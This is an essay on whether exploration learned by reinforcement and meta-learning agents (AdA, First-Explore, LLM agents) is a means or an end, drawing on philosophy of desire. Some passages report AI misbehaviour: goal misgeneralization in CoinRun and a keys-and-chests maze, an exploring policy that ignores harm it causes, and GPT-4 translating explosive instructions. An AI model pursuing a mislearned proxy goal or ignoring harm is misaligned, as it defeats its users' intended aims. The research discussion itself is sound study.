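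*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), from DeepMind, is the largest demonstration of the method outside language models. It describes an agent called AdA, trained in XLand, a simulated world of ramps, walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids that the agent sees in the first person. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for every moment the goal is met. The world also has simple rules for how objects react when they come near each other. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube, for example, might replace both with a purple cube and a new black cube.

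The task generator can fully or partly hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment. In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. Combining one pair of objects creates one, but combining another pair destroys objects the agent needs. The team included similar dead ends in the training tasks to discourage agents from triggering every rule they could. In such a task, an agent that experimented just to see what would happen could make the goal impossible for the rest of the trial.

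XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, of which the team generated 25 billion for training. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and each episode had one to six trials. The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters, and a version for two cooperating players had 533 million. Early in training, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that the team had trained the same way. The team gave neither agent extra shaping rewards. Training the single-player version took about five weeks, including a week for the smaller agent.

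The team then froze AdA's weights and gave it 1,000 new tasks. Its score in the last trial improved on more than 80 percent of them when it had more trials. On Wrong Pair Disappears, it tried different combinations in the early trials, and once it found the right one, it collected the correct objects more efficiently. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

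To compare AdA with people, the team designed 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who each first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Both AdA and the players scored higher when they had more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply as the players on most tasks. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People solved Spacer Tool, in which the player has to push two fragile objects together with a third, but AdA did not. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that people could not, probably because it demanded very precise handling. The "human timescale" in the paper's title refers to how quickly AdA masters a new task, not to its training, which took 100 billion steps.

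With a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to explore did not make it worse when it had only one chance. This may suggest that AdA explores less when there will be no later trial, as the two-arm calculation recommends, and it had the information to do so. At each step it received the number of trials remaining (exact up to five, with a separate signal for more than five), the time left in the current trial and the time until the last trial.

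However, AdA does not appear to use this information. Its first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes across the whole range of tasks. If AdA had given up early reward to explore for later trials, its first-trial scores should have been lower in the longer episodes. The team suggests that exploring in the same way may simply be the best policy in XLand. This is plausible because an agent often has to discover a hidden rule before it can earn anything, so experimenting is also the best way to score in the current trial. The other possibility is that flawed training made AdA short-sighted, since it learned from the rewards in every trial and discounted later ones. AdA may have behaved differently in the two kinds of episode despite the similar scores, but the scores are not evidence that it explores specifically for the sake of future trials.

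The choice of training tasks also had a large effect. Randomly drawn tasks gave poor results because most were too easy or too hard. The best method kept an archive of about 1,000 tasks and trained the agent only on those. A task's place in the archive depended on the average size of AdA's temporal-difference error on that task, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. The team measured this error only in the last trial, because exploring produces large errors in earlier trials even when the agent is doing well. They credit the idea of such a score to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 paper on curious control systems.

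AdA's training included a signal that resembles curiosity, but the signal was used to choose tasks and was never part of the agent's reward. Within a task, AdA earned nothing extra for actions that led to a surprise. The signal also measured surprise about reward, so a television showing random static would have raised it only if the static made AdA misjudge how much reward it would get. Still, it is fair to say that AdA's exploration required both task reward and a program that kept finding tasks AdA had not yet mastered.

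Memory mattered just as much. In XLand, networks with attention, which can look back at particular earlier moments, learned to adapt, but a plain recurrent network, the older kind of memory that Duan and Wang used, did not. The version of AdA that trained on at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. When the team trained an agent on up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it kept improving in episodes that lasted more than half an hour. A longer memory did not help without the longer training episodes, because the agent had no chance to learn to use it. More recently, *METTA* (2026) tested an agent with a long-term neural memory in mazes. The agent covered more of each maze than the comparison agents, revisited less ground from one trial to the next, and needed the fewest steps.

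### When exploring costs too much to learn

In the two-arm example, an ideal agent tries the unknown arm whenever it has at least two pulls. But an agent at the start of training may not go back to an arm that pays 1, even after finding it. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, show that this can prevent an agent from learning to explore from task reward alone.

Suppose that after trying the unknown arm, the agent picks the better arm on each later pull with probability p. Its average reward on those pulls is 0.2 + 0.5p. A perfect agent, with p at 1, earns 0.7, as before. An agent that chooses at random, with p at 0.5, earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 from always pulling the known arm. If p is 0.6 or less, trying the unknown arm loses reward however many pulls there are. Training will then teach the agent to avoid the unknown arm. Once it does, it can no longer learn what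 to do after finding a good arm, so more training only reinforces the avoidance.

Norman and Clune built a bandit like this, with one arm that always gave a reward of 0.5 and others that gave 0 on average, though the best of them gave much more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of exactly 50 in 100 pulls. When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up a sure reward, RL² did well.

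They also built two navigation tasks. In the treasure rooms, an agent moves blindly around a grid where two thirds of the hidden objects reduce its reward. In the ray maze, it can see three possible goals, each with a 30 percent chance of being good, but cannot tell in advance which are traps. The table gives the average total reward per episode.

| | First-Explore | RL² | HyperX | Random actions |
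|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | Not reported | 5.2 |
| Treasure rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In the ray maze, RL² learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every trap but also every reward. HyperX, a meta-reinforcement-learning method that adds a novelty bonus during training and gradually reduces it to zero, also did badly. A bonus helps an agent that rarely finds rewards, but this agent found them often enough to learn that exploring lowered its total reward, and it retained that lesson as the bonus faded.

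Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploit policy tries to earn as much as it can in one trial, using what earlier trials revealed. Training strengthens the explore policy's behaviour in a trial if the exploit policy then does better than it had before, regardless of the explore policy's own score. After training, the researchers test how many trials of exploring give the highest total reward and build that number into the final agent. In the ray maze, this agent explores by walking into possible traps, which loses reward at first but more than makes up for it later. It averages 0.47, while perfect play would average at most 0.64.

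This solution makes the explore policy an odd mix of the two agents in the furnished rooms. Like the key agent, it is trained only on task reward and gets nothing for novelty itself. But it has no reason to stop exploring, so if the program did not switch to the exploit policy, it would keep gathering information in the last trial, when that information would no longer be useful. It also ignores any losses or harm its exploring causes. Norman and Clune warn that a kitchen robot trained this way might try out dangerous mistakes while learning a recipe, and they propose adding a safety penalty.

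They also suggest that AdA succeeded because its tasks did not demand such sacrifices, and they describe AdA as always maximising its return in the current trial. DeepMind's evidence shows only that AdA's first-trial scores did not depend on how many trials would follow. Still, both findings support the conclusion that training on task reward readily produces exploration when it quickly leads to more reward, but much less reliably when the agent has to lose reward first.

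### Language models that learn to explore

Unlike AdA, a language model has already been trained on text about slot machines, mazes and guessing games, and it can keep a record of earlier attempts in its context, the text it uses to produce its next words. But language models often explore poorly, even on simple bandits, unless they are trained to explore. Since 2025, several groups have trained them to do better, using the same outer and inner loops.

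In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 8 billion parameters ten groups of tasks that require finding something out, including twenty questions, Battleship, Wordle and a murder mystery. The model usually made 20 attempts at each task. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that failed or took much longer, and trained the model to prefer the better one. After training on about 22,500 attempts, the model's average success rate had risen by 47 percent relative to its original rate.

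To test whether the skill carried over to new problems, the researchers left one group of tasks out of training at a time. A model trained on the nine groups other than bandits improved at picking a bandit's best arm from 42.25 to 62.25 percent. On Mastermind, the code-breaking game, the gain was very small. What the model learned transferred to some tasks, but it was not a single skill that worked everywhere.

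Tajwar and colleagues say that "curious" in their title means gathering only the information a task requires. They contrast this with intrinsic motivation, in which a bonus drives the agent to find out whatever it can. Their training penalises unnecessary questions, because an attempt that includes them takes more turns and is less likely to be chosen as the good example. An agent that liked asking questions for their own sake would have been trained not to show it, at least in these games.

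The model in that study explored within a single attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters across several attempts, which is closer to RL². The model had up to three trials at each task. After a failure it wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and it could read this in the next trial. Training gave each action credit for later trials as well as its own:

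credit in trial 1 = return in trial 1 + 0.6 × return in trial 2 + 0.36 × return in trial 3

The table compares this model with the best one the researchers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each attempt separately. It shows the percentage of tasks each model had solved by its first, second and third attempt.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training across trials |
|---|---|---|
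| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the model trained across trials did worse than the other model on its first attempt but much better by its third, as we would expect from the value of information. It also did better overall by the objective it was trained on. If a success counts as 1 and successes in later trials are discounted as above, the Minesweeper results are worth about 0.60 for this model and 0.54 for the other.

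The model trained across trials may have started weaker because it had less practice at first attempts, not only because it deliberately sacrificed them. Both models trained on the same total number of attempts, but up to two thirds of this model's were second or third trials. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so the improvement there must come from learning from mistakes rather than from discovering hidden information. Jiang and colleagues also found that the model trained across trials made more varied attempts than the ordinary one. The original model made the most varied attempts but was one of the least successful, so variety alone is a poor measure of useful exploration.

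The discount between trials works like γ in the two-arm example. The higher it is, the more weight the agent gives to what exploring makes possible later, relative to solving the task at once. A value of 0.9 worked best for Minesweeper, where most of the board is hidden, while 0.6 was better for Sokoban and Webshop. The model also did better than one trained in the ordinary way on two kinds of household task that it had not trained on. In one of these, cooling an object and putting it somewhere, it succeeded on 81.0 percent of tasks, against 58.1 percent with ordinary training.

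In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward a language model only for its result in the last trial, including in games against other agents. This removes the problem that Norman and Clune identified, at least in part, because a bad result in an early trial no longer lowers the reward. In the two-arm example, if only the last pull counted, trying the unknown arm earlier would not lower the reward. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains models across several attempts, as Jiang and colleagues do, and finds substantial improvement on a range of tasks that the models had not seen.

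By contrast, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) finds that language models trained only to complete tasks do not reliably explore on their own. They settle too early on familiar patterns and learn little about their surroundings. Adding a separate reward for exploring and letting the model explore before it receives its task improved both exploration and later performance. The ordinary model in Jiang and colleagues' study fits this description, since extra attempts hardly helped it. Task reward teaches a model to explore when training includes later occasions where the information helps it earn reward. Without those occasions, designers have to reward exploration directly, which produces something closer to the novelty agent.

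Commercial models have also become much better at exploring unfamiliar environments. The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games without instructions, in which a player must work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a skilled human, and exploratory actions count in full (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent, for that level. When the test appeared in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 percent.

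*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3 percent on the 25 public games by itself. The same model reached 85.1 percent inside a system that gave it a lasting memory and had it write a working model of each game as it played. Some of the ability to explore therefore came from the surrounding program, which makes it harder to say whether any motive for exploring would belong to the model or to the larger system.

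These scores measure how efficiently a system finds out what it needs, not why it explores. A system that explored only to win would do well, and so would one that also liked exploring but stopped in time. Every unnecessary action lowers the score, so both have the same reason to stop exploring once they know enough.

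## The view that learned exploration is only a means

On the simplest account, the key agent wants keys and opens drawers to find them. Its designers rewarded it only for getting keys, and it learned to search only because searching led to that reward. On this view, the agent opens drawers as a means to an end, just as people grind coffee beans to make coffee, and only an agent with a novelty bonus explores for the sake of exploring.

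### What the reward function fixes

In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues that a reinforcement learner cannot deserve blame because it has no say in its own ends. One of his premises supports the view that learned exploration is only a means. He says the reward function determines "those things the agent seeks for their own sake", and a designer or biology has to specify it before learning can begin.

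His example is an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it has not yet found where the cheese is. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will choose the cheese. More experience will not teach it to prefer grapes, because experience changes only its estimates and its policy. Sripada thinks the same is true of machine learning in general. A program can learn only if some standard determines which changes count as improvements, so learning cannot supply that standard.

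Sripada argues that experience corrects a reinforcement learner's first value estimates but not its reward function. This is a reply to the hope that a bad starting point would stop mattering, as it does with beliefs. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, provided neither was certain at the start. The learner's first value estimates are like their initial opinions. The reward function is more like the rule that scores opinions for accuracy, which stays the same however often the coin lands heads.

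In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) uses the term "intrinsic aims" for the things that an agent's reward function specifies. Each aim has a weight that measures its importance to the agent. Sripada does not discuss exploration, but his premise applies easily to the two agents. The novelty agent has two intrinsic aims, the key and new sights, and β sets the weight of the second. Its appetite for novelty is therefore basic and final. The key agent's only aim is the key. If it has accurate estimates and makes no mistakes, it will search only when searching is the best way to get keys, now or in later trials.

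This makes the view hard to refute. If the key agent kept opening drawers when it had nothing left to gain, a defender of the view could always blame poor training.

The key agent also learned at two speeds, so it is not obvious which reward function is its own. Sripada considers agents that learn their reward functions, and argues that a higher-order reward function, fixed in advance, limits which lower-order ones such an agent can knowingly and competently select. For the key agent, the higher-order function would be the task reward. This argument shows that the process must start with a fixed reward function, but the agent could still want what the lower-order function rewards for its own sake. Sripada's examples of intrinsic aims include nourishment and safety, which evolution presumably favoured because they helped our ancestors reproduce. By the same reasoning, if the outer loop had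 given the key agent an internal reward for finding things out, finding things out would be one of its intrinsic aims.

Sripada also allows new things to become sources of reward. In his example, someone with an inborn liking for company and displays of athleticism becomes attached to the Detroit Lions football team, after which the team itself produces reward signals. When he says the reward function is fixed, he means that the inborn basis for such attachments is fixed. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives learning a larger role. He argues that the reward function depends in part on conditioned reinforcement, in which things become rewarding through association with other rewards, and on adopting the incentives that other people pursue. Designers of agents like the key agent don't normally add a process of attachment. Sripada's premise therefore supports the view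 that the key agent explores only as a means, unless training produces such a process or an internal reward for exploring.

### Knowledge without curiosity

Nagel argues that agents can learn a great deal without wanting knowledge. If she is right, the key agent's success does not show that it was curious. Her example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At first it rated moves at random, and a lucky win could make a bad move look good. Playing millions of varied games corrected such errors. In many positions, AlphaZero now ranks a move first because that move is the best, and it would also be right in similar positions. Nagel counts this as knowledge, gained as a by-product of pursuing wins.

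Nagel then asks what curiosity adds. In chess the whole board is visible and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, so feedback always comes soon. Animals see only part of their surroundings, and food may be scarce. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, is superhuman at chess and many Atari games, but it scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge after a million rounds of training. She cites an estimate that random play reaches the first reward in that game about once in 500,000 attempts.

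Curiosity gives an agent something to learn from between such rewards, and it directs exploration away from what the agent already knows. If food comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions, an animal may never learn the steps from hunger alone. A curious animal may already have learned some of them and can put them together when it needs food. Nagel therefore expects natural selection to make knowledge a primary reward, one that animals do not have to learn to want.

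MuZero's failure cannot be due only to a lack of curiosity, since the agent without a bonus in the random network distillation experiments averaged 2,497 points on the same game. The key agent also falls between Nagel's two kinds. She describes incurious exploration as occasionally inserting random actions, but the key agent searches methodically and learned to do so from task reward. It therefore has some of the advantages she attributes to curiosity. It seems closest to her example of a monkey that wonders which of two hiding places contains food, which she treats as a clear case of inquiry for the sake of something else. Her argument does not rule out that the key agent is curious, but it implies that the agent's knowledge is not evidence of curiosity.

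### The comparison with an ideal agent

A more technical argument starts from an ideal, the Bayes-optimal agent. This agent begins with the correct probabilities for the tasks it might face, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses whatever gives the highest expected return. If training brings the key agent close to this ideal, information should affect its choices only through the reward that information is likely to bring.

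In a bandit whose arms pay either 1 or 0, the ideal agent has to remember only two numbers for each arm, s and f. If every payout rate is equally likely at the start, both begin at 1. Each payout adds 1 to s, each failure adds 1 to f, and the chance that the next pull pays is s / (s + f). After three payouts and one failure, s is 4 and f is 2, so the chance is two thirds. These counts are the beliefs b in the formula for V_h(b), the value of a bandit with h pulls left. In that formula, information has value only if it improves later choices.

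Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how closely trained networks match the Bayes-optimal agent. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions and episodes of 20 steps. For each task they trained ten networks with memory and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes. They measured the difference between the two agents' probabilities on the prediction tasks and between their rewards on the bandits. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agent. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour.

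Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the agents kept in memory. They trained another network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. When they translated the trained networks' states into the ideal agent's, the outputs hardly changed. Translation in the other direction was often inaccurate, probably because the trained networks keep details that the ideal agent discards. In predicting a coin, for example, only the totals matter, so the ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a trained network may be in two different states.

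This is good evidence that the networks keep track of what they have learned and use it well, but weaker evidence about what they prefer. Several policies can be equally good on a bandit, so Mikulik and colleagues counted only differences in reward. An optimal network that always chose the less familiar arm when both arms had the same value would earn as much as any other optimal agent and pass the test perfectly. The result is therefore compatible with a preference for the unfamiliar, as long as acting on it sacrifices almost no reward.

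The similarity between the memories also needs careful interpretation, because a network's memory can contain information that the network doesn't use. On the bandits, even untrained networks had memories that translated well into the ideal agent's states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because a large random network retains a trace of everything it has received.

Ordinary meta-training is not designed to make agents seek or avoid the unknown. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning it acts in unfamiliar situations as though it knew the probabilities. People tend to avoid such situations. The paper describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to ambiguity and risk. Designers who want an agent to respond to its own ignorance in a way that expected reward does not justify therefore have to train for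 it. This favours the view that ordinary learned exploration is only a means.

The argument applies only to agents that training has brought close to the optimum. Mikulik and colleagues warn that on harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not find it. RL² fell well short of the Gittins index with 50 arms, and in Norman and Clune's ray maze it learned not to explore at all. When an agent explores more than is optimal, we cannot use the theory of ideal agents to tell whether it values exploring for its own sake or has learned badly.

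### Does a means require a belief?

Someone who wants to go to the shop as a means of getting milk believes that the shop sells milk, and no longer wants to go if they learn that it doesn't. The key agent may have no such belief about exploring. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied had something like beliefs about how often each arm gives a reward. But the outer loop may have produced habits that exploit the fact that trying an arm now can lead to better choices later, without anything in the network representing that fact. If so, it seems wrong to say that the agent wants to explore as a means.

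One reply is that reward can shape an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't consult any estimate of value when it acts. Sripada distinguishes between using value to make a decision and using it earlier, during learning. His example is policy-gradient learning, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. Mikulik and colleagues used this method for their bandits. An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time. It has those probabilities because training raised or lowered them according to the rewards that followed, even though they are not estimates of how good the moves are.

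Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, bases an account of agency on a similar idea. He compares AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, with DQN, one that learned to play Atari games. AlexNet's label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training supplied the right answer for each picture separately. In an Atari game, an action that scores nothing may lead to a screen where points are available, and DQN's learning rule passes credit for those points back to the earlier action. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, an agent learns to respond selectively to its inputs through a process with this sensitivity. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase reward over a whole episode.

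The sensitivity belongs to the learning process, and a network with frozen weights still qualifies because its outputs result from that process. Butlin considers the objection that action requires reasoning at the time of acting. He replies that this requirement would put DQN in the same class as AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

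Butlin does not count most bandit-solving programs as agents, because pulling an arm leaves the situation unchanged. A meta-trained network arguably qualifies, because it receives the result of each pull as an input and the outer loop strengthens pulls whose results help it choose better later. Duan and colleagues trained one network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it explored better than the one they trained on reward. But Butlin denies that systems trained only to copy an agent are agents themselves, so on his view the copying network did not explore as a means to anything. His account has the odd consequence that two networks could make the same choices, yet only the one that had learned from reward would be acting instrumentally.

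Butlin's account explains why the key agent explores, but it doesn't establish that the agent wants to explore as a means. He says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habit. However, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that use a model to search through the consequences of their actions can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. If the key agent opened a drawer because it predicted that doing so would reveal the key, there would be good grounds for saying it had the missing belief. If it has only well-trained search habits, its exploration serves to get keys, but "instrumental desire" may be too strong a term.

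### Trained for a purpose or acting for it

The key agent explores because exploring led to keys in training, but that may not tell us what it explores for now. A heart pumps blood because pumping kept earlier animals alive, yet a heart doesn't pursue survival. Butlin answers that selection and learning can give a part its function, whereas goals belong to whole systems that have learned from reward over episodes of interaction. This answer distinguishes the key agent from a heart, but it still relies on the agent's history, so it does not settle what the agent is pursuing now.

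Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that depends on the agent's present reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would be just as good for it, provided that the alternative were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. For an agent that follows policy π, the main condition is

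expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the outcome fixed as π would have produced it

where π̂ is an alternative policy. Sometimes only a set of outcomes together meets the condition, and then the agent intends all of them. The set must contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire destroys Alice's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because the insurance money alone satisfies the condition.

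The definition distinguishes the two agents in the furnished room. Suppose the key is worth 1 to each agent, the effort of searching subtracts 0.1, and the new sights along the way are worth 0.5 to the novelty agent and nothing to the key agent. The alternative to searching is to wait by the door.

| | Key agent | Novelty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search the room | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Wait, with nothing guaranteed | 0 | 0 |
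| Wait, with the key guaranteed | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, with the new sights guaranteed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wait, with both guaranteed | 1 | 1.5 |

The key agent would rather wait than search if it were guaranteed the key, so it searches with the intention of getting the key. The novelty agent would prefer waiting only if it were guaranteed both the key and the new sights, so it intends to get both.

The definition also covers intermediate steps. A coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, because if it already had them it could skip that step. Likewise, the key agent intends to find out where the key is. If a screen by the door showed the right drawer, the agent would do better to walk straight there than to search. Ward and colleagues prove that an outcome can be intended under the same structural conditions as in an earlier formal account of instrumental goals. The agent's decision must be able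 to affect the outcome, and the outcome must be able to affect the agent's utility. To tell whether finding out is only a means, we can suppose that the agent is certain to get the key. The key agent then has no reason to find out anything, while the novelty agent still has a reason to look around.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs or rewards. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such guarantee and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

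For other agents, the behavioural version can mislead. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the danger easier to detect. Similarly, an agent that stops searching when handed a key may have learned to stop whenever it holds one, whatever it was searching for.

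Ward and colleagues also apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers then put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept heading for the end of the level. By this definition, it had not intended to get the coin, although its training rewarded getting it. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

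This is a problem for the claim that the reward function determines what an agent seeks. Sripada could reply that the first agent was ignorant, and that more training with coins in other places would have corrected it. That is probably true of an agent that is still learning. But if the agent's weights are frozen, we can infer from the reward function only what it would have pursued with better training.

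The key agent looks more like the second CoinRun agent, because its key was in a different place in every room. But varying the key's position does not by itself separate searching for the key from looking around. If the key was always hidden at the start of training episodes, the two always occurred together, as the coin and the end of the level did. Separating them would take some rooms where the key is in plain sight and looking around only wastes time, or rooms where careless searching can put the key out of reach for good. XLand had tasks somewhat like the second kind, where combining the wrong objects could destroy something the agent needed. The case for treating learned exploration as only a means is strongest for agents that often met such situations in training and learned to hold back.

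## The view that learned exploration can become an end

People often come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it only for what it brought. If an artificial agent can change in the same way, the key agent may have learned to search in order to find keys and later come to want to search for its own sake.

### Money, virtue and the sea

The classic example of a means becoming an end is money, in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill argues that money is in itself no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, since its whole worth lies in what it buys. Yet many people come to want money for itself, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their desire to spend it declines. Mill thinks this happens through association, because money has helped to satisfy so many other desires that merely having it becomes a pleasure. He says the same of virtue, which people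 first value because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and which some come to love for itself.

Mill also held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to describe the miser's money as part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), accused him of a glaring contradiction, because if people desire money for itself, pleasure is not the only thing they desire. This objection is a problem for Mill's hedonism but not for his observation about misers. A more serious problem for applying that observation to machines is that Mill equated desiring something as an end with finding it pleasant, so an agent that feels nothing could not become a miser in his sense.

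The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, described the change without relying on pleasure. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still crave the sea when he is a wealthy banker. A good craftsman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport also reasoned that if curiosity is not an instinct, people must acquire it, and it must have gained a force of its own.

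Some of his evidence comes from animals. Rats that had learned a habit when they were hungry often performed it when they were full. Others kept to a long, difficult path for a time, even after they had learned a short and easy one. In a third experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears very often, though a microscope showed no irritation.

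These results show that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but Allport also needs to show that the behaviour has become an end in itself. They do not show that the rats wanted to clean their ears or take the long way round. Another of his examples is a mollusc that kept burrowing in time with the tides for several days in a laboratory without tides, and it would be odd to say that the mollusc had acquired a new end.

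The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice could turn a skill into a motive, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet people normally walk and dress in order to do something else. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk may do it for its own sake, but loses that motive once walking becomes automatic. Interests such as science and art last because nobody completes them. On this account, exploring could become a lasting interest because there is always another room, but interest in any one room should end once the agent has seen all of it.

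### What the reward theory allows

Arpaly and Schroeder, who hold the reward theory of desire, accept that people acquire final desires, as the baby does for its mother's company. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the simpler case of someone who tries a new food, finds it rewarding and forms a final desire for it. Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, agrees that this matches how people learn to want new things, but she worries that the reward system offers no way to tell a person's authentic desires from those that their surroundings have instilled.

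However, the new food may not be a new end. Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. He thinks Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that she had wanted something like this all along, perhaps anything that tastes like chicken, and had just discovered that frogs' legs qualify. The frogs' legs were rewarding from the first bite, whereas the mother's company, at least in Schroeder's telling, became rewarding through what it led to. An appetite for exploring that grew out of an appetite for keys would have to develop the way the baby's appetite for its mother's company did.

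### How a stored value can outlast its reason

Suppose a drawer hides the key one time in four, the key is worth 1, and the effort of opening a drawer costs 0.05. An agent that works out the value of opening a drawer each time will calculate

value = chance of finding the key × worth of the key − cost = 0.25 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.20

If an agent with a computed value already has the key, the chance falls to zero, the value becomes −0.05, and the agent leaves the drawer shut. An agent with a cached value still acts on the 0.20 that training has stored for opening a closed drawer.

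Whether such an agent opens drawers when it already has the key depends on its training. If it often saw closed drawers while holding the key, it could learn a separate, lower value for that situation. If every trial ended as soon as it picked up the key, it could not learn that value, so it will rely on what it learned about closed drawers in general and may keep opening them with nothing to gain.

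Most agents that calculate also rely on stored values. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an online essay, describes agents that use a model of the world to predict where a plan will lead. They cannot apply the real reward function to an outcome they have only imagined, so they judge it by a learned estimate. The essay treats these estimates as the agent's desires and concludes that such an agent is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. This suggests another way for exploration to become an end. If training had attached a high stored value to having seen the whole room, an agent could plan the quickest route round the furniture without considering whether seeing the room served any further purpose.

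It is disputed whether a stored value amounts to a desire. The temporal-difference equation has separate terms for reward received (R) and estimated future reward (V). People may have a similar distinction. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) describes recent work suggesting that we represent both the expected value of actions and the reward of outcomes. Learning can give the sight of an unopened drawer a high V. That sight will then strengthen the steps that led to it, just as the blinking light came to excite the monkeys' dopamine cells. But nothing in the equation turns V into R. The agent would need some further process for that, such as the attachment Sripada describes in football fans.

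Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to the reward received, which matters to their account of addiction. They hold that drugs cause the brain to overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be, and that this drives addicts to take the drug without strengthening their final desire for it. By the same reasoning, an agent that overestimated the value of drawers would be mistaken about them and would not want to open them for the sake of it.

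Pober locates desire in the expected reward instead. In his example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. If desire depended on the reward received, Homer would not have wanted the bar, which seems wrong. Pober adds that a desire has to be able to move people before they get what they want, and the signal for received reward comes too late for that. He treats a cue as a sign that someone desires what it predicts, so even if the agent stores a high value for drawers, its response to a drawer would reveal a desire for the key rather than a desire to open drawers. He notes that cues can also become objects of final desire, though he leaves the explanation to others. On either version of the reward theory, then, a high stored value is not enough to make exploring an end.

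### Keys that open nothing

The closest experiment is about collecting keys, which was useful in training and later became useless. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze game containing keys and chests. When the agent reaches a key, the game adds it to an inventory in the corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens and uses up a key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for picking up keys.

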